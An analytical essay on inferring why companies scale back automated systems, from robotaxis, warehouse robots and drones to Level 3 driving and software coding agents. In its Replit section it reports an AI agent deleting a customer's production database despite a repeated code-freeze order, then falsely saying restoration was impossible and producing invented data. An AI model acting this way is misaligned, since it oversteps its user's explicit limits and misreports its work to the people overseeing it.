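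Outsiders still have a hard time telling when a company that suspected a safety problem should have reached a decision about it. For example, Waymo restricted some freeway driving about eight weeks before its June 2026 recall report. A gap like that may come from careful investigation, legal caution or both.

The recall duty is also a limited test of PACCAR's motives. If PACCAR had determined that its prototype parts contained a safety defect, it would have had to report the defect even with an observer in the cab. But a part can be insufficiently tested without having a known defect, so the lack of a recall report would not show that PACCAR's concern was purely legal.

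Rule 407 covers measures taken after an injury that would have made the injury less likely. An injured person can't use such a measure to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. A judge may allow it for another purpose, such as challenging a witness's testimony. The judge may also allow it to prove ownership, control, or that a precaution was feasible, if the company disputes that point.

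Whether Rule 407 bars someone from using a pause in service to prove negligence depends on whether the pause came before or after the injury. Suppose a robotaxi injures Ana on a freeway on May 1. The company stops using freeways on May 10 and returns to them in July, and another of its cars injures Ben in August. Ana can't use the May pause to prove that the company was negligent, but Rule 407 doesn't stop Ben from trying.

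The protection has other gaps. Some federal courts don't apply it to measures a government forced the company to take, and state courts have their own versions. California's rule doesn't cover strict product liability claims, in which the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. In Texas, a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect is admissible to prove the defect. A company that keeps its whole fleet has no purchasers to notify, but Aurora expects to start selling trucks to customers in 2027.

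A partner's request can itself create legal exposure. If one of Aurora's trucks had injured somebody in the first two weeks, and PACCAR had told the court it had no control over how Aurora ran the service, a judge might have admitted the observer's later move as evidence that PACCAR did have some control.

### Why the court's limit doesn't bind an analyst

The committee that drafted Rule 407 gave two reasons for it. The first is that a later precaution is weak evidence of earlier fault, because people also take precautions after accidents that were nobody's fault. The second, which the committee considered stronger, is that the law should not discourage people from making things safer.

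An outside analyst usually wants to know whether a system is safe enough now, not whether to award damages. A retreat is some of the best evidence available on that question, because the company or its partner knew more than the public and chose to cut back. The analyst can also use it to check particular statements. If a company says it could not have restricted its service sooner, but made the change overnight by changing a setting, it has shown that the restriction was feasible.

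The committee's first reason still applies outside court. PACCAR's request doesn't prove that Aurora was careless on May 1, much less that the trucks were dangerous. The second reason also deserves some weight, because if journalists and investors treat every retreat as an admission of fault, companies will have a reason to retreat less often or hide it better.

### Tesla's product names

Tesla's dispute with the California DMV was about a safety claim rather than where or when its cars could drive themselves. In July 2022, the department accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Both were driver-assistance products that required a person to pay attention and be ready to take over. A state law that took effect in 2023 also bars companies from marketing such features in ways that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous.

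Tesla replied that the department had known about the names for years without objecting, and that the company told drivers to stay attentive. In 2024 Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the Full Self-Driving name. This narrowed the claim but did not change where the system could be used or what drivers had to do, since they already had to supervise it.

In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that the marketing had been misleading. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days, but the department put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before any suspension of sales. Tesla responded that no customer had come forward to complain and that its California sales would continue. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would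 avoid the suspension.

Tesla changed the names after the department objected to them, which fits legal pressure much better than a newly discovered fault. The change could still affect safety, because a system that relies on an attentive driver becomes more dangerous if its name leads the driver to relax. Outsiders could test whether the new name helped by comparing how often drivers ignored the car's attention warnings before and after the change, but they would need Tesla's data.

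Tesla did make one change to its cars around the same time. In January 2026 it stopped including Autopilot's lane-steering feature as standard on new cars in the United States and Canada, although cars already on the road kept it. New buyers who wanted the car to steer itself now had to pay extra for Full Self-Driving (Supervised). If California's order had been the only reason, Tesla could have made the change in California alone, or kept the feature under another name. Removing it in two countries looks more like an attempt to sell subscriptions, though the order may have given Tesla a convenient time to do it.

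## Testing for an economic cause: warehouse robots, delivery drones and hands-off driving

When Tesla stopped including lane steering on new cars, it was probably trying to earn more from a feature that worked. Companies that scale back a system for economic reasons usually do so because it costs more than it earns.

Outsiders can sometimes check whether a company that seemed to scale back for economic reasons did so after injuries it kept quiet. Large US warehouses must send their yearly injury totals to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which publishes them by site. If a company closes three robotic warehouses and keeps five, anyone can look up whether workers were getting hurt more often at the three than at the five.

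Cuts made for economic reasons tend to start at the least busy sites, and often coincide with the end of a contract or the arrival of a new model. If the technology later improves, the service will probably stay closed, because a better robot doesn't bring in more customers.

Company accounts are often the best evidence of an economic cause. When a company concludes that its equipment will earn less than the value recorded in its accounts, it has to record the difference as a loss, called an impairment charge. Auditors review the charge and executives can face penalties for misstating it, so it is harder to fake than a press statement. But it shows only that the equipment lost value, and a safety ban would produce the same charge.

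### What a monitor adds to a fare

If a monitor earns $30 an hour and rides in a robotaxi that makes 2.5 paid trips an hour, the monitor adds $12 to the cost of each trip. At its original $4.20 fare in Austin, Tesla would have lost $7.80 on each ride before paying for the car or the electricity.

Idle time raises the cost per trip because the company pays the monitor whether or not there is a passenger. An eight-hour shift costs $240. If the car spends two of those hours at a charger, it makes 15 trips instead of 20, and the monitor's cost per trip rises from $12 to $16. Remote staff are much cheaper because they can divide their time among many cars.

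| Arrangement, at $30 an hour | Cost per vehicle-hour | Cost per trip at 2.5 trips an hour | Cost per trip at 1 trip an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor in each car | $30.00 | $12.00 | $30.00 |
| One remote employee watching 4 cars | $7.50 | $3.00 | $7.50 |
| One remote assistant for 40 cars | $0.75 | $0.30 | $0.75 |

The last row is close to Waymo's ratio of about 70 assistants for 3,000 cars. If only half the cars are on the road, the cost doubles but is still a tiny fraction of a monitor's pay.

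A cut at the quietest sites can still have a safety cause. Using the same figures, suppose a regulator requires a monitor in every car and the average fare is $20. In a busy district with 2.5 trips an hour, the monitor costs $12 a trip, which the fare covers. In a quiet district with one trip an hour, the monitor costs $30 a trip, so the company loses $10 on each one. If it closes the quiet district, the decision will look purely economic to an outsider with a map and the accounts, even though the monitor requirement caused the loss.

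### Kroger's robotic warehouses

In 2018 the US grocery chain Kroger partnered with Ocado, a British technology company, to build 20 automated warehouses where robots sort online grocery orders. In November 2025 Kroger announced that it would close three of them, in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida, the following January and keep five others open (Mistry, *Kroger to close three automated delivery fulfillment sites, incur $2.6 billion charge*).

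Kroger (2025) told investors to expect charges of about $2.6 billion from the closures and from the rest of the automated network "not meeting financial expectations". It later booked $2.5 billion. The charge covers centres that stayed open as well as the three that closed. It also includes a cash payment to Ocado, according to an amended Kroger filing. Ocado Group's *Update on Kroger Partnership* (2025) puts the payment at $350 million and says it also compensates Ocado for a planned centre in Charlotte, North Carolina, that Kroger decided not to open.

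The choice of sites seems to fit an economic cause. Ken Fenyo, a former Kroger executive, told Grocery Dive that Kroger had put the centres outside cities, where too few people ordered and drivers had to travel too far. Chain Store Age reported that Kroger planned to keep using automated centres where demand was denser. The timing fits too, because Kroger had signalled a site-by-site review in September. Bisnow's *Kroger To Pay $350M To Close Robotic Warehouses* reports that Kroger's chairman, Ronald Sargent, said the company had neglected new stores because it had put so much capital into other areas such as fulfilment centres.

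Much of the work went back to people. Kroger moved orders to its stores and expanded its partnerships with outside delivery companies. The closures were expected to eliminate more than 1,000 jobs, an average of over 300 per centre, according to a USA Today report cited in Total Retail's *Kroger to Close 3 Automated Delivery Fulfillment Sites, Losing $2.6B*. Some of those workers may have been drivers, but the automated warehouses evidently still needed a lot of staff.

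The retreat continued in 2026. Sobeys, a Canadian grocer, decided in January to close one of its three Ocado centres, according to AJ Bell's *Ocado backs cash flow view but shares slump after mixed half-year*. By July, Kroger had delayed the opening of a Phoenix centre by two years, according to Quilter's *Ocado results highlight just how challenging a year it has been* (2026).

A dangerous fault in the robots probably doesn't explain why Kroger and Sobeys both cut back on the same technology within months of each other. Such a fault in a shared system should stop it everywhere, but Kroger kept five centres running and Sobeys kept two. The injury totals for Kroger's eight centres would be a good further check.

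Ocado's headline results could mislead anyone using them to follow these closures, because they include termination fees from the customers that shut down its robots. According to Ocado Group's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026), revenue rose 54 percent in the first half of the year, to £1,037 million. Without the effects of the Kroger and Sobeys closures, it rose 1 percent. Adjusted earnings more than quadrupled to £432 million, but without the closures they fell from £92 million to £81 million.

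### Walmart's shelf scanners

Walmart was unlikely to take a large write-down when it stopped using shelf-scanning robots, because they came from a supplier whose contract it could end. Bossa Nova Robotics made the six-foot machines, which rolled along the aisles and used cameras to find missing or misplaced products. Walmart had them in about 500 stores and planned to expand to 1,000, according to Retail Dive, but it ended the contract in November 2020.

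Walmart's statement, quoted in CBS News' *Walmart laying off shelf-scanning robots to let humans do the work*, described what the company had learned from the partnership but mentioned no fault. Das (2020), in *Walmart Unplugs Its Fleet of Shelf-Scanning Robots*, lists the reasons the Wall Street Journal reported: Walmart had found simpler methods that worked just as well, more of its employees were now in the aisles collecting online orders, and the head of its US business had suggested that shoppers might react badly to the robots.

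The robots may have been working as well as ever. Before online orders took off, checking the shelves more often meant paying somebody to walk the aisles. By late 2020 Walmart was already paying workers to walk the aisles to fill those orders, so having them report empty shelves cost very little extra. Bossa Nova's founder, Sarjoun Skaff, said its hardware and operations had "excelled", according to Fierce Electronics' *Walmart fires store robots, but Bossa Nova remains bullish*. Skaff had a commercial interest in saying so, but his claim is compatible with Walmart's decision. Bossa Nova reportedly laid off half its staff.

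The worry about shoppers' reactions may have been partly about safety, since a six-foot robot might bump into someone. But Walmart kept its floor-scrubbing robots (Retail TouchPoints, 2020), so it can't have been very worried about robots moving around its stores in general.

### Amazon's Blue Jay

In October 2025 Amazon introduced Blue Jay, a ceiling-mounted robot with several arms for sorting and moving packages in its same-day delivery warehouses. Amazon developed it in about a year, whereas earlier robots had taken more than three. By January 2026 the company had shelved the project and reassigned the team, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Shelves Blue Jay Warehouse Robot Months After Its Debut* (2026).

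BGR's *Amazon Quietly Abandoned Its Robot Innovation* attributes Amazon's decision to cost, implementation problems and changing priorities. Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs in October and, according to Interactive Brokers, about 16,000 more in January, so almost any project it dropped that winter would have coincided with layoffs.

The other economic tests don't help much here. Amazon was testing Blue Jay at only one warehouse, in South Carolina, so it had no less busy sites to close first, and the project was probably too small to appear separately in its accounts. Ending it probably changed little for warehouse workers, because they were still handling the packages almost everywhere else. "Implementation problems" could mean a performance problem, such as a slow gripper, or a safety problem, such as an arm that might hit somebody. Cost is the most likely main reason, but the evidence is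 much weaker than for Kroger.

Amazon did not make clear at launch that Blue Jay was a prototype, but a spokesperson called it one after the project ended, according to TechBriefly's *Amazon shuts down Blue Jay warehouse robotics project after six months* (2026). The label matters because ending a test is not a scope reduction. An outsider should rely on the company's description from before the project ended, because afterwards the company has an obvious reason to make the project sound smaller.

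### Amazon's drones and the missing switches

Amazon's delivery drones stopped flying because of a safety problem, but an earlier cost saving may have contributed to it. On December 16, 2024, two of its MK30 drones crashed within four minutes of each other at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon. One cut power to its propellers at 217 feet and the other at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting on NTSB documents, reports that faulty readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures height, had led the software to register a landing. A recent software update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain.

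Accounts differ on whether it was raining. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. A copy of the agency's record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* lists the weather as good enough to fly by sight, which doesn't exclude light rain. The accounts agree that the update caused the crashes. Amazon was still testing it, so the crashes happened where they were unlikely to hurt anyone.

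Amazon kept delivering to customers in Arizona and Texas for another month, then paused on January 17, 2025. It told Chain Store Age that the December crashes were "not the primary reason" for the pause. Amazon later said that dust could, in extremely rare cases, cause an altitude sensor to give a wrong reading, but that this had never led to a safety event in service. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Amazon's changes in March. The drones returned about two months after the pause began, according to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*.

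This fits a safety cause very well. Amazon stopped flights in Texas as well as in dustier Arizona, changed the system, waited for the regulator's approval and then resumed. The explanation holds whether dust or the crashes worried the company more, since both involved incorrect altitude readings.

The previous model, the MK27, also detected the ground with two metal prongs called squat switches, which Amazon left off the MK30. The prongs stuck out underneath the drone, and the ground pushed them in on landing. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, the software confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. At 217 feet neither prong would have been touching anything, so a false lidar reading alone would not have confirmed a landing.

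Suppose each sensor wrongly signals a landing once in 10,000 flights, and the errors are independent. Replacing a single sensor with a two-out-of-three vote would reduce the error rate from one in 10,000 flights to about 3 × (1/10,000)², or one in 33 million. The real benefit would be smaller because the same mud could jam both switches.

Nobody outside Amazon knows why it removed the switches. Bloomberg's article points out that engineers often drop parts that seem redundant to save money and weight, but that is only a general explanation. Amazon may also have thought the switches less useful because the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet, whereas the MK27 could land in a customer's garden.

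Amazon called the article misleading. It said it had found ways to replicate the switches, that the MK30 was safer than its predecessors and that regulators had validated the design. It also objected to the assumption that the old sensors would have prevented the crashes, and that assumption can't be tested. Still, if the replacement had fully done the switches' job, two drones shouldn't have shut down in mid-air because of a wrong altitude reading. Amazon's fix used several sensor inputs to keep one bad lidar reading from causing an accident, much as the old vote had done.

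If the switches were removed to save money, an economic decision helped create the hazard that later grounded the fleet. An outsider who looks only at the weeks before a retreat would miss this, so it helps to compare the system with earlier versions and list the protections that were removed.

In August 2025 Amazon also ended drone deliveries in College Station, Texas, its longest-running market, after residents had complained about noise and the mayor had opposed an expansion. By November it had started flying the same model in Waco, San Antonio and a Detroit suburb, so a fault in the drone is an unlikely reason for leaving College Station. Local opposition, perhaps along with weak demand, is more plausible.

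Some of the later incidents suggest that overhead cables are a separate hazard. In November 2025 a drone clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a delivery in Waco. *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026) reports that another drone hit a fibre-optic cable and a garage during takeoff in Michigan on November 20, 2026. Amazon plans its flight paths around known obstacles such as power lines, but a thin cable to a single house may not be on its maps. The FAA is investigating the Michigan crash. If Amazon now stops delivering to homes with overhead cables, the restriction would match the hazard. If it leaves Michigan but keeps serving similar streets elsewhere, cost or local opposition would be a better explanation.

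### Carmakers and the price of looking away

Carmakers have recently withdrawn systems whose costs come largely from making them safe. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road. A Level 3 system lets the driver look away under approved conditions, but the driver must take over within seconds when alerted.

BMW began offering its Level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3, in Germany in March 2024 for €6,000. It worked at up to 60 km/h, but not in construction zones, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry weather below 3°C, according to BMWBlog. BMW dropped it from the updated 7 Series in 2026 because demand was too low to make it profitable. Its replacement, a Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. It costs €1,450 on another BMW, the iX3.

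Mercedes-Benz left its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, out of the updated S-Class. Drive Pilot reached 95 km/h in Germany, but in the United States it worked only on some highways in California and Nevada, and it could not operate in rain or at night, according to Particle.news' *Mercedes Pauses Drive Pilot Level 3, Drops ‘Eyes‑Off’ From Upcoming S‑Class Refresh*. A spokesperson said development was expensive and the benefit to customers was narrow. Mercedes has given no date for a return, according to heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*, but WardsAuto reports that the company is developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h).

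Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, said in February 2025 that its Level 3 system was ready, but had shelved it by August. Reuters' *Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance program as it downscales software ambitions* (2025) cites three people who blamed high costs, technological challenges and doubts about demand. According to EVMagz, the company gave limited demand as its only reason and said the technology was still ready to use. Stellantis never launched the system, so this was a cancelled expansion rather than a scope reduction.

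The signs of an economic cause are strong for Mercedes and BMW. Both made the change when a model was due for an update, and neither announced a fault. In June 2025, Mercedes was still releasing a software update that made Drive Pilot available more often, including in certain construction zones (Mercedes-Benz USA, 2025). A dangerous fault would also have required the companies to deal with cars they had already sold, but the announcements concerned new models.

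TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that demand and profit don't fully explain BMW's decision. It contends that BMW had "managed rather than solved" the problem of handing control back to a driver who has been looking elsewhere. This is plausible and helps explain why so few people bought the system.

### Whether the cost is separate from safety

The €4,550 price difference between BMW's two systems is a rough estimate of what it was charging customers for permission to look away. A driver who spends 50 hours a year in slow motorway traffic in suitable weather, and keeps the car for five years, would get 250 hours of use at about €18 an hour. With only 20 suitable hours a year, the price would be about €45 an hour. Idle time raises the cost of each robotaxi trip in the same way.

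Some of the limits that kept those hours low were there for safety. A distracted driver might need ten seconds to take over. In that time, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h, which is about the speed Mercedes is now aiming for. The system has to handle whatever happens over that distance while nobody is watching the road.

The same requirement makes the equipment expensive. Carscoops attributes BMW's costs to lidar, powerful computers and extra validation. A Level 2 car needs less of this because the driver is supposed to notice what the sensors miss. S&P Global (2026) also names liability and regulation as reasons for the move away from Level 3, and concludes that the early systems worked technically but couldn't recover their costs.

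The decision was commercial, but part of the cost was the sensors and validation needed to make the systems safe. If these had cost almost nothing, or if far more customers had been willing to pay, BMW and Mercedes would probably have kept their systems. The withdrawals show that Mercedes had not found a way to make Drive Pilot both safe enough and useful enough at a price people would pay, but not that it was dangerous at 95 km/h on a dry German motorway.

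A company facing an expensive safety requirement can save money by dropping the function or by weakening the protection, but only weakening the protection makes the remaining service more dangerous. Mercedes and BMW dropped the function when they stopped offering systems that let drivers look away from the road. If Amazon removed its drones' squat switches to save money, it weakened the protection and kept flying.

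The Level 2 replacements have their own risk, since they rely on the driver to do the work of a paid monitor. In March 2026 the NTSB found that overreliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-off Level 2 system. If drivers look away as much as they did with Level 3, the carmaker will have cut its costs and legal exposure while making its cars more dangerous. The risk depends largely on how reliably the car detects that the driver has stopped watching the road, and the NTSB's recommendations included improving that detection.

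## Applying the tests to software agents

BMW and Mercedes dropped their Level 3 systems from new models, but a company that runs a software agent can change the product for every customer overnight, because most of it runs on the company's own servers. Safety, liability and cost are still the likely reasons for reducing an agent's scope, but there is much less public evidence to tell them apart.

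### What scope means for an agent

An agent's scope is the tools and accounts it can use, the data it can read or change, the money it can spend, and the actions that require approval. Replit, whose agent builds and runs apps for people who may not be programmers, describes these limits in some detail. The table draws on Replit's documentation, its release notes, and Releasebot's *Replit Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a third-party copy of earlier notes. A production database holds the live data behind a published app.

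| Part of the scope | Replit's rule in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tools | The agent can write, test and run code, and create advertising campaigns |
| Files on the user's computer | The user chooses which folders the agent can reach |
| Live customer data | The agent can read the production database but can't change it |
| Purchases | The user approves the seller, the total and any recurring charges |
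| Publishing repairs | The user publishes them, unless an experimental setting lets the agent do so |

If Replit tightened any of these rules for an existing function, that would be a scope reduction. The purchase rule isn't one, because Replit introduced it in November 2026 together with the ability to shop.

### Why a retreat is harder to see than on the road

Anyone can count robotaxis on a freeway, but only the customer can see an agent's work. Customers also have different settings. In September 2025, Replit (2025) introduced four autonomy levels, from "Low", in which the agent only works through a task list, to "Max". Since October 2026, large customers have been able to set different rules for each of their teams. Two users could therefore accurately report opposite behaviour on the same day.

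The model behind the agent can change too. Replit's "Auto" setting, added in August 2026, chooses a model for each part of a job, so the same request may get different treatment an hour later even if no rule has changed.

Software companies also have no equivalent of the recall report. The nearest public record is often a news summary. The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry on Replit's best-known failure, titled *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). It refers to "permanent data loss", but the customer got the data back. The OECD labels the entry's summary as AI-generated, so it is useful for finding an incident but a poor source for what happened.

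### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent. After nine days the agent deleted the production database, which contained records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr. The app used one database for both testing and live data, and the agent could write to it. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, and had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters.

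The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he restored it manually (Fortune, 2025). Much of the press coverage treated the false answer as a cover-up. SaaStr also mentions that the agent may simply have lacked access to Replit's documentation about backups. That wouldn't explain the invented reports and user data that SFist (2025) describes.

Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was separating test databases from production databases. He also promised better backups and a planning-only mode. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying the separation would prevent this kind of deletion "categorically".

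Replit's cut fits a safety cause well. It came days after the damage and removed the access that had made the damage possible. Replit applied it to customers generally, although the complaint had come from one customer. Saving money is an unlikely motive, since two databases per app cost more to run than one.

Publicity may have mattered as much as the hazard, because Lemkin was describing the experience to a large audience. Replit's user forum may show whether less prominent customers had reported similar deletions months earlier. If they had, and Replit had left the design alone, the publicity probably explains the timing of the change.

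The planning-only mode fit the problem less well. SaaStr pointed out that it would let a user discuss ideas safely during a freeze but wouldn't enforce the freeze. Lemkin kept using Replit anyway and praised its "mega improvements".

As of early December 2026, Replit's documentation still says the agent can't modify a production database. But the agent can do so indirectly by changing the structure of the test database, because publishing the app applies those changes to the live one. If the agent removes a column, publishing that change deletes whatever customers had stored in it. Replit flags changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves, so part of the protection now depends on the user understanding the warning. The documentation also describes this limit only for Replit's own databases, so an app that keeps its data with another provider may not have the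 same protection.

### A safeguard that came and went

Dated notes and saved copies of the documentation show what happened to Replit's safeguards after the incident.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Replit begins separating test and production databases | Narrower scope |
| September 5, 2025 | Plan mode arrives | Users can choose a narrower scope |
| February 13, 2026 | The agent can read production databases | Wider scope |
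| April 3, 2026 | Replit fixes a fault in the Plan mode switch | The chosen limit works as described |
| Between May and December 2026 | Replit retires the switch | Users must ask for the limit in words |

Replit's release note *April 3, 2026* (2026) reports that the software had until then "silently ignored" the choice when a user turned on Plan mode after sending a first message. Those users wrongly believed they had put the agent in a mode that couldn't change their code. The note doesn't give the date the fault began.

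In May 2026, Replit's *Plan Mode* documentation described a separate mode for planning without changing code or data. By December, the planning page said that the switch "is no longer used". Replit wrote that its models could now recognise when a request needs planning, and advised users to "say explicitly when you want a plan without changes".

In July 2025, an explicit instruction to change nothing failed. Models have improved a lot since then, and Replit may still block changes behind the scenes when a user asks only for a plan, so the agent isn't necessarily more dangerous without the switch. But anyone who counted Plan mode as a technical barrier should stop doing so until they have tested it.

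The removal doesn't appear in Releasebot's copies of the notes from August 21 to November 13, though Replit may have announced it in June or July. Most of the changes listed in those copies widened the agent's scope, for example by letting it investigate faults in live apps and send messages to other chats.

### Amazon's disputed review rules

Amazon's case is less clear, because the company denies both that AI caused the damage and that it introduced the rule that newspapers reported.

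In February 2026 the Financial Times linked Amazon's AI coding tools to outages at its cloud business, AWS. Amazon replied that there had been one brief interruption in December, which affected a single cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions. It blamed a "misconfigured role", a set of permissions that allowed more than it should have. A senior Amazon employee, quoted in The Stack, told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and that there had been two such outages. Amazon calls the claim of a second outage "entirely false".

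Both explanations of the December event could be true. An agent has the permissions of the account it uses, so a misconfigured role can widen the agent's scope without anyone deciding to. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have caused the same outage. Still, it responded with "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents. If the rule does cover agents, Amazon reduced their scope by adding an approval step after the damage, however the cause is described.

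*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March, one of which locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change.

Amazon called the reports of new approval requirements false. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's description of the cause as "unrelated to AI" is overstated, but its main point, that its systems should have stopped one engineer's mistake from spreading so far, is reasonable.

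The internal documents complicate the denial. Roytburg describes a meeting document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents until somebody deleted the reference. Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to its most critical deployments. NDTV then reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important systems, during which engineers needed two reviews before deploying a change.

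If the two reviews applied to all code, whether or not AI wrote it, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI while still requiring more people to check AI-written code before it reached customers. That seems the most likely reading, but only the text of the rule would confirm it.

Even the rule that Amazon denies wouldn't necessarily have been a scope reduction. A tool that suggests code to an engineer isn't acting autonomously, so requiring a second reviewer wouldn't reduce its autonomy. The rule would have reduced scope only where agents had been changing live systems by themselves. If Amazon kept the second review only for AI-assisted changes after the 90 days ended in about mid-June, the newspaper's account would look much more credible.

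### People back in customer service

Companies that bring back human customer service staff seldom do so because the software was dangerous. An outsider needs to separate cases caused by harm, such as a lost payment, from those caused by poor answers, labour disputes or cost.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, about two-thirds of the total. It later compared the assistant's work to that of 700 employees. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality", according to Fortune (2025). Klarna began a trial of remote customer-service staff in what Siemiatkowski called "an Uber-type of setup", Finextra reports.

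The scope of Klarna's AI assistant may not have changed, although many outlets described the company's plan to hire customer service staff as a reversal. A Klarna spokesperson told CX Dive that the assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries. The new staff would replace the few thousand human agents Klarna already employed through outside firms, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*.

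Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026 Klarna estimated the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, a fifth more than the earlier figure. If inquiries also grew by a fifth, the assistant's share of them stayed the same.

The complaint about quality is harder to assess. Klarna also said that repeat issues had fallen by 25 percent since it launched the assistant. A drop like that usually suggests better service, but it could also come from customers giving up. The share of customers who asked for a person, and how long they waited for one, would be more useful evidence.

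In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service positions after introducing a voice bot. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal and argued that call volumes were rising. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologised and admitted that it had not adequately assessed the positions. It had overestimated how much work the bot would save, but it didn't announce that the bot would do less. The union's pressure explains the timing of the reversal better than a newly discovered fault in the bot would.

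McDonald's came closer to a real retreat when it decided in June 2024 to end a trial of automated drive-through ordering with IBM at more than 100 US restaurants, after customers had posted videos of badly wrong orders. Ending a trial isn't a scope reduction in the strict sense, though, and McDonald's still expected voice ordering to be part of its future.

Taco Bell had installed voice ordering at more than 500 drive-throughs. In August 2025 it said it was reconsidering where to use the system, and suggested that employees might do better at busy restaurants. Customers had complained about errors, and one had tried to order 18,000 cups of water. A wrong order delays the most people at a busy restaurant, so concerns about quality or cost would lead to the same cut. A safety problem, such as the system ignoring allergies, should have led Taco Bell to switch it off everywhere or have employees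 check orders that mention allergies.

Any such comparison also needs a count of the people who were already helping, as Presto's overseas order-takers were.

### Running the same tasks again

An outsider can gather better evidence than press coverage provides by testing the agent directly and keeping dated copies of its documentation, its release notes and the default settings of a new account. Replit publishes an index of its documentation pages, which makes it easier to save all of them and notice when one disappears.

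Asking the agent about its own limits is a bad idea. One customer reported in the forum thread *New agent Build & Plan modes* that the agent had described planning as free. According to Replit's later documentation, the company charges for all of the agent's work in Plan mode. Replit may have changed its pricing in between, but the agent had also been wrong about Lemkin's backups.

The tests should be harmless and realistic. The agent could delete a record from a database of invented customers, email the tester's second address, publish a page, or put a cheap item in a basket and try to check out. Each run gets one of four results: the agent finished alone, asked first, refused, or failed for some other reason. Combining the last three would make an agent that had become less competent look as if it had lost permissions.

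Suppose the agent finishes 45 of 50 tasks without approval in March and 30 of the same 50 in September. If nothing had changed, a gap that large would appear about once in a thousand comparisons.

Comparing task by task uses more of the information. If 15 tasks that used to finish now stop for approval, and none has moved the other way, chance is a very poor explanation. With no real change, each switch would be equally likely in either direction, and the probability that all 15 would go the same way is 2 × (1/2)^15, or about one in 16,000. In the least favourable case, 20 tasks that used to finish alone no longer do, and all five of the earlier exceptions now finish alone. The probability of a split at least that uneven is still only about one in 250.

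Small changes are much harder to establish. If only three tasks differ and all three now need approval, chance would produce a split that one-sided a quarter of the time.

Repeated runs show which tasks have varying outcomes even when the policy stays the same. For example, an agent might ask for approval before sending an email on half of its attempts. If the tester runs every task five times on each date, this agent would go from never asking on one date to always asking on the next in only about 1 in 1,000 comparisons. A change that large is therefore probably due to a new rule.

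The next step is to sort the 15 affected tasks by what they do. If they all involve deleting data, the company has probably added one approval step, and the drop from 90 to 60 percent mostly reflects how many deletion tasks the tester chose to include. Describing the agent as "a third less autonomous" would then be misleading. If the tasks have nothing in common, a new, more cautious model is a more likely cause than a deliberate restriction.

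A tester should also keep the settings fixed, use at least two accounts on the same price plan, and run a few of the tasks on a rival company's agent. If in the same week both agents start asking for permission before they send email, the cause may be the email provider.

### When an approval step is ordinary design

A company may add an approval step for reasons unrelated to any failure. According to Tessl, a company that makes tools for AI-assisted programming, Anthropic added a plan mode to its coding agent, Claude Code, about a month before Masad promised one. Retool's *Plan mode for app building* announces a similar step and mentions no incident, only the customer's wish for "further control". Replit also has commercial reasons to offer planning, because it can save money and produce better software, and Replit charges for it.

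Replit would therefore probably have introduced Plan mode even if its agent hadn't deleted Lemkin's database, though perhaps a few months later. Plan mode is also optional, so customers who prefer the agent's old scope can keep it. The separation of development and production databases is much stronger evidence of a retreat, because it removed an ability the agent already had, applied whether or not the customer wanted it, and came within days of the damage.

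Changes to default settings fall somewhere in between. If a company switches existing customers to a setting that requires more approvals but lets them switch back, most will probably keep the new setting, so the typical agent's scope shrinks even though the maximum doesn't. A tester can detect this only by keeping one old account with its settings untouched and opening a new account for each test.

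### Whether people who approve still catch mistakes

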